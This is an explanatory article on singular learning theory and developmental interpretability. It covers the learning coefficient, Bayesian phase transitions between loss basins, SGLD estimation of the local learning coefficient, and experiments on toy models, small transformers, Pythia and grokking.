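# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: basins and phase transitions in neural network training

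## What is singular learning theory, and why does it predict learning in stages?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings compute the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced its central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001, and set out the theory in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). The theory implies that a Bayesian learner's belief can move abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

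Developmental interpretability is a research programme that tries to apply singular learning theory to real networks. Its researchers study how structure forms inside a network during training, hoping to check whether an AI system has learned what its designers intended. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others built up the programme at Timaeus, a research organisation, and most of them moved to Resolution, a nonprofit, in 2026.

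### Parameters, loss and basins

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once the parameters are set, the network turns each input into a probability for each possible output. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the data. In singular learning theory, it is the average, over the data, of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer.

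Every setting of the parameters therefore has a loss. With two parameters one can draw this as a landscape, where the parameters are map coordinates and the loss is the height. Real networks have millions or billions of coordinates, but people still speak of the loss landscape. A basin, here, is the neighbourhood of one minimum of the loss. (Elsewhere the word often means the set of starting points from which training would roll down to that minimum, which can be a quite different region.)

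Ordinary training adjusts a single setting of the parameters, w, to reduce the loss, while a Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings. The learner begins with a prior, φ(w), and each new data point multiplies the weight of w by the probability w gave to that data point. After n data points, the resulting distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those points. A region can hold much of the posterior either because its loss is low or because its volume is large. A large region with slightly higher loss can therefore outweigh a small one with lower loss, but the volume is hard to measure.

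### Regular and singular models

In classical statistics, a model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. (Technically, the Fisher information matrix, which records those rates, is invertible everywhere.) For example, fitting a straight line has one best setting, the loss around it is a quadratic bowl, and the posterior concentrates around the bottom as a bell curve. The bell curve has a width of about 1/√n in each of the d parameter directions, so its volume falls as n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of n^(−d/2) is (d/2) log n, using natural logarithms here and below, so each parameter contributes (1/2) log n regardless of its role in the model.

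One of the smallest two-layer networks multiplies its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so that y = abx. If the true function is zero and the data are pure noise, the excess loss (the loss above the best achievable) is proportional to a²b². This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross made of the two axes. No quadratic bowl fits the loss at the origin, where the axes meet, because changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged while changing both raises it.

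This model is singular, and so are standard neural networks. Some of the redundancy exists at every parameter setting, since doubling a and halving b never changes the function. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that symmetries like this would be a technicality if they were the only kind of redundancy. Singularity matters because different regions of the loss landscape have different amounts of degeneracy, which is the freedom to change the parameters with little or no increase in loss.

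### The volume law

To measure degeneracy, take a minimum and ask how much of its neighbourhood has an excess loss below some small threshold ε. Call that volume V(ε). Watanabe proved that as ε falls towards zero the volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. When the volume belongs to one basin, λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, of that basin, a name that comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. A low λ means that the volume drains away slowly, so that many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one.

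The table applies the law to four cases. Each parameter ranges from −1 to 1, and the last column gives the share of the region that qualifies at ε = 0.0001.

| Excess loss | Where it is below ε | V(ε) | λ | m | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁² | interval from −√ε to √ε | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
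| a²b² | a star hugging both axes | 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The last row needs an integral. The condition is |ab| < √ε, so for a given a, |b| can be as large as √ε/|a|, or 1 if |a| is below √ε. Integrating these widths over a gives the expression in the table, and for small ε the term with the logarithm dominates. At a typical point of the cross, moving off the cross raises the loss and moving along it does not, which is why λ is 1/2, as for w₁². The logarithm comes from the extra area near the point where the arms meet.

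For harder loss functions, Watanabe uses the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, while the volume element gains factors u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for smallest. The function a²b² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The bowl w₁² + w₂² needs the substitution w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, which turns it into u²(1 + v²) with a volume factor of |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

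λ depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the loss, and to what power. It isn't quite the flatness of a basin, because, as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out, λ does not measure curvature. The functions w² and 100w² have the same λ, and the steeper walls change only the constant c. A loss that is the sum of the squares of eight of its ten parameters has λ = 4. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss is quadratic in every direction and λ = d/2. Degeneracy lowers λ below that value.

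### From volume to free energy

The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior. To compute it, integrate φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over the region and take out the loss at the best point as a factor. What remains is, roughly, the integral of exp(−nK(w)), where K is the excess loss. That exponential is near 1 where K is well below 1/n, and near 0 where K is well above it. The integral therefore comes to about V(1/n), the volume of settings with excess loss under 1/n, which by the volume law is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

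F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the loss at the best point, and the error stays bounded as n grows. When λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formula reduces to the classical result.

The sketch ignores sampling noise. A learner has only the loss on n samples, not the average over all possible data, and much of the difficulty comes from that difference. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that in Hironaka's coordinates the noise converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process and adds only a bounded random term.

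*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions in full. The data points must be independent draws from one distribution. The parameters must lie in a bounded, closed region, with a well-behaved prior that is positive around the optimum. The log-probabilities must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that they equal their own power series (networks built from ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, need separate treatment). The most restrictive condition is "relatively finite variance", which requires the mean square of the gap in log-probability between the best setting and any other to be at most a fixed multiple of the gap's mean. In particular, all the best settings must make the same predictions.

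This assumption holds automatically if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe says that if no setting does and the model is singular, the assumption fails in general and the free energy behaves differently. A language model trained on human text presumably falls into this second case. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

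The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The learner's expected loss on the next data point equals the expected rise in free energy when n increases by one. The growth rate of nL + λ log n is L + λ/n, so the loss exceeds L by λ/n. With λ = 25 and 10,000 data points, this excess is 0.0025, the same as for a regular model with 50 parameters. So 2λ works as an effective number of parameters, and a huge network with a small λ can generalise like a small model. This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas a trained network is a single parameter setting. Watanabe finds that picking the single best-fitting setting does worse in singular models.

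The free energy formula can also be interpreted in terms of description length. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string of data a higher probability when more short computer programs output it. Troiani and Murfet proved that the code length this distribution assigns to n data points is at most the right-hand side of the free energy formula plus a bounded term, though much shorter codes may exist.

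### Two basins

Put two basins in one landscape. Basin A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5. Basin B fits the data better, with loss 0.09, but has λ = 25. Take m = 1 for both and leave out the bounded terms:

F_A = 0.10n + 5 log n

F_B = 0.09n + 25 log n

Basin A has the lower free energy until n reaches about 19,800, where 0.01n = 20 log n. Beyond that, basin B has the lower free energy.

| Data points n | F_A | F_B | Posterior odds |
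|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,130.3 | A, by more than 10³⁶ to 1 |
| 19,000 | 1,949.3 | 1,956.3 | A, by about 1,100 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 2,047.6 | B, by about 7 to 1 |
| 21,000 | 2,149.8 | 2,138.8 | B, by about 57,000 to 1 |
| 30,000 | 3,051.5 | 2,957.7 | B, by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1 |

Between 19,000 and 21,000 data points, almost all the posterior probability moves from one basin to the other. Both free energies change smoothly, but the odds are the exponential of their difference, so the crossing looks like a jump, called a Bayesian phase transition. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the general version. If the landscape is divided into finitely many regions, the free energy of the whole is, to leading order, that of the region with the lowest free energy. With many basins, each may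 dominate over some range of n, the number of data points, and those ranges are the predicted stages. He lists the jumps among the difficulties for AI alignment because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

In the formula, the loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only as log n, so a basin that becomes dominant late must have the lower loss. If it also had the lower λ, it would have dominated from the start. The typical transition is therefore to a more complex solution, with lower loss and higher λ, once there is enough data for the lower loss to outweigh the higher λ.

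The figure of 19,800 is approximate. The omitted bounded terms could shift it somewhat. If they raised B's free energy by 10 units, say because the prior gave B little weight, the switch would come about 1,100 data points later. The calculation also treats the two losses as fixed, while the formula uses the loss on the data actually drawn, so the switch point would vary between datasets. More broadly, Murfet told Filan that the theory leads one to expect transitions, but that nobody knows all the lower-order terms, which could prevent a transition in a real system.

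Here n is the number of data points, not training steps. The posterior at n = 20,000 is what a Bayesian would believe after seeing 20,000 examples, and it doesn't involve a path through the loss landscape. Gradient training moves one parameter setting along a path, often using the same examples many times. No theorem extends the two-basin result to gradient training, so whether trained networks behave similarly has to be tested by experiment.

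### How much is known about λ for real networks

The numbers 5 and 25 were invented for the example. Exact values of λ are known for few actual networks, because each architecture needs its own resolution of singularities. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ in 2005 for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and Aoyagi extended this to deep linear networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues call deep linear networks the most realistic setting with known values. Aoyagi also has results for some three-layer networks (input, one hidden layer, output), including some with ReLU units.

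The newest general result, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026), gives upper bounds on λ for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and swish, assuming the network can represent the true function exactly. The bound matches the already known values for networks with one input, but it can be loose for networks with more. For example, in the matrix version of y = abx, with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a true function of zero, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value for even d is 3d²/8. When d = 10, the network has 200 parameters, so the regular formula would give λ = 100. The bound is 50, and the exact value is 37.5. For anything like a modern language model, researchers have to estimate λ numerically.

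## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how reliably can it be estimated?

Lau and colleagues also express the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent λ in the volume law, in bits. Singling out a set that fills a fraction V of a region takes log₂(1/V) bits, so halving an already small loss threshold adds about λ bits.

### What curvature leaves out

Researchers have long tried to judge the complexity of a trained network by the flatness of its minimum. They usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures, and its rank is the number of nonzero curvatures. The table compares the trace and rank with λ for three losses in two parameters.

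| Excess loss | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w₁² (w₂ is free) | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2w₁² + w₂⁴ | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |

A flat direction adds nothing to the trace, so the trace is 4 in every row. The rank differs in the second row but is the same in the first and third, because a quartic direction has zero curvature at the minimum, just as a free one does. For sums like these, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing.

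Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterized. In the small network y = abx, if the true function is y = x, the excess loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². With a constant of 1, the Hessian trace is 4 at a = b = 1. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the trace is about 200. The LLC is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of parameters don't alter the LLC.

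λ still measures complexity relative to one particular model. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single parameter, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Here λ is 1/2 for the identity and only 1/16 for the lookup table, so the lookup table counts as the simpler solution. They accept a point made by the critic Joar Skalse, that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. One would also have to show that low λ goes with simplicity in some sense that doesn't depend on the model. They suspect that this holds for neural networks, but have no proof.

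### From a tempered posterior to an estimator

One could find λ from the free energy formula by computing the free energy of the basin, subtracting nL and dividing by log n. This requires an integral over all the parameters, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. In 2013 Watanabe introduced the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which avoids the integral and needs only an average loss.

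The average runs over a tempered posterior, proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβLₙ(w)). When β, the inverse temperature, is below 1, the data have less weight and the distribution spreads out. We write a for nβ and K for the excess loss, and ignore sampling noise. By the argument behind the free energy formula, the integral Z(a) of φ(w) exp(−aK(w)) is proportional to a^(−λ) when a is large and the multiplicity m is 1. The average of K under the tempered posterior is therefore −d(log Z)/da = λ/a, and multiplying it by a gives λ.

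Watanabe's choice is β = 1/log n. The average of nLₙ is then nL + λ log n, which matches the free energy to leading order. Lau and colleagues subtract the loss at the trained parameters, w*, and obtain their estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

Even with perfect sampling, the finite dataset adds a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)) to the estimate, which is about 1.2 when λ = 25 and n = 10,000. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate also approaches λ slowly as nβ, the factor multiplying the loss in the sampling distribution, grows. For the loss u²v², with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2, but the estimate is 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000.

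Watanabe's result applies to the whole parameter space, but the LLC describes one basin. Lau and colleagues therefore multiply the tempered posterior by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), which favours parameters close to w*. The average loss then has the same form as in Watanabe's result, with some exponent in place of λ. They conjecture that this exponent equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

### Drawing the samples

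The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which costs about as much per step as ordinary training:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a small random batch of training examples and record the loss of w on it.
3. Move w by (h/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)], where h is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the batch loss. Then add Gaussian noise of variance h to every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Discard the early records, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

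The gradient term moves w towards lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards w*, and the noise keeps it from settling. With small enough steps and a long enough run, w visits regions of parameter space roughly in proportion to their probability under the localised posterior.

β controls how far up the sides of the basin the samples lie, since their average excess loss is λ/(nβ). γ controls how far they can stray. If γ is too small, the chain of samples can wander into a region with lower loss, and if it is too large, the pull swamps the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the loss. Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. Steps that are too small leave the chain bunched near w*, which makes the estimate too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that inflate it or make the run blow up. They advise running the chain until the recorded loss is flat,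 because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

### How the settings enter the answer

A quadratic loss shows what these settings do to the result. Along a direction with curvature μ, the excess loss at distance u is μu²/2. The localised posterior is then a bell curve with variance 1/(aμ + γ), so the average excess loss is ½μ/(aμ + γ). After multiplication by a, the direction contributes

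½ · aμ/(aμ + γ)

Suppose γ = 10 and the basin has three directions, with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0. Two directions affect the loss, so λ = 1.

| Curvature μ | a = 100 | a = 1,000 | a = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A direction gets half weight when its curvature equals γ/a. Much flatter directions add almost nothing to the estimate, even though they count in full towards λ. A finite estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions steeper than a threshold the researcher chooses. Unlike the LLC, it also depends on how the model is parameterized, because stretching a coordinate changes its curvature.

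The derivation requires w* to be a local minimum, but a network stopped partway through training is generally not at one. For example, suppose the loss is (u − 0.1)²/2 and the sampler starts at u = 0, where the loss is only 0.005 above its minimum. With γ = 10 and a = 1,000, the estimate is about −4.5, although λ = 1/2. The samples settle near the true minimum, so their average loss is below the loss at the starting point, and multiplying by a magnifies the difference. The volume exponent cannot be negative here, so a negative estimate must be wrong. A smaller displacement can lower the estimate but leave it positive, in which case the sign does not reveal the error.

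### Checks against known values

Estimates of λ can be checked directly on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact values. Lau and colleagues randomly generated about 550 of these networks, with between roughly a thousand and 100 million parameters, and ran 10,000 to 50,000 SGLD steps on each. The estimates closely followed the true values across this range, both at an exact optimum and at parameters found by ordinary training.

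The test conditions were favourable because the data came from a network of the same kind, so the model could represent the truth exactly, and Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size class. Aoyagi's formula also gives the lowest LLC among all the best parameter settings, whereas the estimator is applied to only one of them. Lau and colleagues expect little difference between the LLCs at these settings, but they do not know.

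Where no true value exists, researchers can still compare estimates made with the same sampler settings. In ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Training loss did not distinguish most of these networks because it had fallen to about zero.

### Compressibility in language models

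A network with a low LLC should also tolerate coarse rounding of its parameters. Suppose one rounds each of d parameters to a grid with spacing s. The cell around w* has volume about s^d, and the set with excess loss below ε has volume about ε^λ. Setting these volumes equal gives (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, which is proportional to λ. The argument is loose because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss set.

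In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a long stretch of each model's training, the point at which this happened rose linearly with the estimated LLC, and the linear fit explained at least 98% of the variance.

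That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fits leave out checkpoints outside the linear stretch and both quantities rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the rounding limit against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves had a similar shape, so anything that grew steadily during training would have correlated with the limit. The match was looser for other kinds of damage. When they replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, the limit mostly rose with the LLC but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise of equal size to every weight gave no simple relation.

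The experiment also shows that practice has moved far from the theory. Urdshals and colleagues found that β = 1/log n, the only theoretically justified setting, was too small for stable estimates, so they used nβ = 30 with γ = 300. By the quadratic formula, a direction then needs a curvature of 10 to get half its weight. They ran chains of 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters, and one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor. They warn that the estimates change with β and may be systematically biased, and that SGLD's convergence theorems assume conditions that some networks do not meet.

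### A test against a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who were not in the group that developed the estimator, tested whether it agrees with a different kind of evidence. They first identified a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation, without using loss geometry. They then compared the circuit with the loss geometry at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it at each position.

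By the end of training, Pythia-1B correctly predicted the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Ji and colleagues switched components off and replaced parts of their output, and found 26 that encode the brackets, track which are open and produce the matching closing bracket. Deleting the 24 dimensions that carried the list of open brackets cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting 24 random dimensions left it at about 60%.

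SGLD did badly when Ji and colleagues ran it with the standard software's settings (γ = 100, nβ = 636 or 1,700, and 160 steps) on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. By the end of a run the weights had typically moved by about 3 times their usual size with the smaller of two step sizes, and by about 7 times with the larger. In each step the noise was hundreds of times stronger than the gradient term. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. With the smaller step size most of the estimates were negative, with medians of −172 and −544 for the two values of nβ, because the chains had found parameters that did better on the test strings than the checkpoint. Limiting the movement to about 5% of the weights' usual size would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the samples reflect only the pull towards w*. These runs used plain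 SGLD, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a version that adapts the step size to each parameter, so these results don't show how far the chains strayed in that work.

Ji and colleagues therefore built a more controlled measurement. They varied one component at a time and required the predictions to stay nearly unchanged. They also replaced the ordinary loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this divergence, and the Hessian there is the Fisher information matrix.

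Within the permitted region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. In a subset of 33 components, terms beyond curvature changed the LLC estimate by a median of about 0.03%. The estimate was in effect the sum from the quadratic example, with the Fisher eigenvalues as the curvatures. The quartic directions that in theory make λ differ from the Hessian rank therefore had little effect at any measurable scale. As a/γ rose towards a million, the sum grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase without levelling off, so there was no natural point at which to read off λ.

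Ji and colleagues measured each component's causal importance by how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero, then compared this with three geometric quantities. The Fisher trace is the sum of all the curvatures. The count is the quadratic sum at a/γ = 1,000,000 and is the closest of the three to the LLC. The gain curvature measures how sharply the predictions respond to scaling the component's whole output up or down.

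The table gives rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, where 1 means two quantities rank the changes identically and 0 means no relation. Each value is a median over components, after the authors removed the effects of the model's loss, weight size and training step. For the count and the gain curvature, they also removed the effect of the Fisher trace.

| Geometric quantity | Own causal effect, all 144 components | Own causal effect, 26 circuit components | Model-wide median causal effect |
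|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace followed causal importance, but a component's trace matched the model-wide trend almost as well as it matched the component's own effect, so it mostly reflected change across the whole model. The count was more specific to each component, but for the circuit it added almost no information beyond the trace. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which adds steepness that only the trace measures.

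λ should behave this way, since w² and 100w² have the same λ. The weak result therefore suggests that the LLC is a poor tool for finding important components, more than that the count was inaccurate. The gain curvature did far better, which is unsurprising because it measures the effect of a small version of the same intervention.

Fisher traces were also harder to interpret for groups of components. At training step 32,000, switching off all eight attention heads in the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the correct closer by 2.80. The effects of switching off each head separately added up to only 0.08, because the remaining heads could compensate. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not in their joint effect (0.03).

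At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated the LLC by sampling. Their method proposes random moves without using the loss, then accepts or rejects each one according to how much it would raise the loss, so that the samples follow the localised posterior. On bracket strings, the estimates ranked the 144 components much as switching them off did, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was 0.16. The natural-text test used only 177 closing brackets, and the team had not identified the circuit on such text. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when they gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, rather than noise in proportion to the usual size of the weights. At the original settings, the estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so the 0.64 correlation is weak evidence about λ itself.

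The authors list as limitations that they used one model, one synthetic task, one batch of inputs and one fixed choice of coordinates, although a second batch gave nearly the same results for the 33 components they remeasured. They also found some signal in plain SGLD estimates whose chains had left the permitted region. Over training, a component's estimate correlated with how well a simple linear readout could recover the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal state (0.46 after the same corrections). Between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow growth of this feature but not the moments when it changed.

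## Do networks pass through such stages when they are trained?

The two-basin calculation describes a posterior, while ordinary training follows a single path through the loss landscape. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps down the slope of the loss on small random batches of data. Its path may never reach the basin a Bayesian learner would favour, or may reach it much later. The posterior can therefore jump at some n without any trained network doing so, and a network can change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

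### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) looks for both kinds of transition in one small network. The network takes in six numbers, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one input is nonzero at a time, so the inputs can share the two hidden dimensions. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The paper proves that the loss has critical points (points of zero slope, whether or not they are minima) where the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In the pentagon solution the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, and in the hexagon solution it represents all six.

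Chen and colleagues could work out λ exactly for this model. The pentagon has loss 0.0687 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has loss 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon fixes two weights and a bias that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds 1/2 to λ. They used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons near n = 600. When they drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets at each n, the switch came between n = 600 and n = 700. The formula holds only as n becomes large, so this agreement was not guaranteed.

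Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at values matching known critical points and dropped quickly from one plateau to the next. The estimated LLC rose with each drop. They conjecture that each dynamical transition has a Bayesian antecedent, which is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. Because a dynamical transition lowers the loss, it normally has an antecedent only if it also raises the LLC, as in the two-basin calculation. All the transitions they observed met this condition, but the lower-order terms left it unclear whether two of them have antecedents.

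The conjecture does not imply that every transition in the posterior also occurs in training. The clearest transition in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in the SGD runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen, but too rarely to show up. They also made plateaus easy to find by deliberately starting one set of runs close to a high-loss, four-cornered solution. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, so only their order is informative.

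### Stages in two transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for stages in the LLC curve. They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. Then they searched each stage for changes in what the network did and how it did it.

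The experiments used two small transformers. The language model has about 3 million parameters, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The regression model has about 50,000 parameters and works on synthetic sequences of number pairs (x, y). Each sequence follows its own hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model has to predict each y. To do well, it must work out the rule from the earlier pairs without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

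| Model | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams) |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
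| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Makes the best guess that ignores earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same decline continues |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

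The previous-token heads and induction heads make up the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. A previous-token head gives each token a record of the token before it. An induction head uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter".

The stages match the structures well but not exactly. The language model's predictions came closest to pure bigram statistics around the end of the first stage, as expected. But the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to read one another's output during the second stage, before the model's predictions or where the heads attended had measurably changed. A stage boundary therefore doesn't mark when a structure begins to form.

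Other training runs of the same models gave similar divisions, but Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and present the two networks as case studies whose results might not hold for other architectures or data. They expect only large changes to show up in the curve, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work. In the title of an earlier version, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but the published title replaces "drives" with "and". No one has used the curve to forecast a change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the LLC evidence as largely retrospective, because researchers match transitions to known events after training.

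### When the LLC falls

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression model's estimated LLC fell by about 56 and its loss fell slightly. This is not the standard Bayesian transition, because a basin with both a lower loss and a lower LLC should have dominated from the start.

The lower-order terms could still allow a switch. Suppose two basins have the same loss and the new one has a λ lower by 10, but the prior gives its neighbourhood so little weight that its free energy starts 80 units higher. The posterior then stays in the old basin until 10 log n reaches 80, at n of about 3,000, and then moves to the new, simpler one.

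Another possibility in gradient training is that n stays fixed and the network takes a long time to find the simpler basin. Moving there lowers the free energy, since reducing λ at constant loss does so for any n above 1. But this explains only why a Bayesian learner would prefer the new basin, not what causes the network to move or when it does. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

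They do have a partial explanation for the regression model. During the two stages when the LLC fell, many weights went to zero in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal values before the output. The output then no longer depended on many other parameters, which should increase degeneracy. But some of the fall in LLC could come from directions that became flatter without becoming free. In the quadratic example, the estimator gives less weight to a direction as its curvature shrinks, even when λ stays the same.

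The simplification is easier to see in a simpler network. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The estimated LLC rose quickly as the network learned to sort, levelled off while the heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers, and fell when they divided the numbers between them. The heads did this even without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

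### Grokking as a move between basins

Grokking is the best-known case of late simplification. A network memorises its training data early but learns to handle new examples only after much more training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat grokking as competition between a memorising basin and a generalising one. Both have a training loss near zero, so their free energies differ mainly in the λ term, and the posterior favours the basin with the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues note that this ranks the basins for a fixed dataset. When the network moves from one to the other depends on the optimiser.

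Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to add numbers modulo 53 (as on a clock with 53 hours), and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. This fits the basin account, but the Hessian trace, an ordinary measure of curvature, followed nearly the same course. It also peaked before the network generalised and then fell, and it diverged from the LLC only afterwards, when it rose again while the LLC kept falling.

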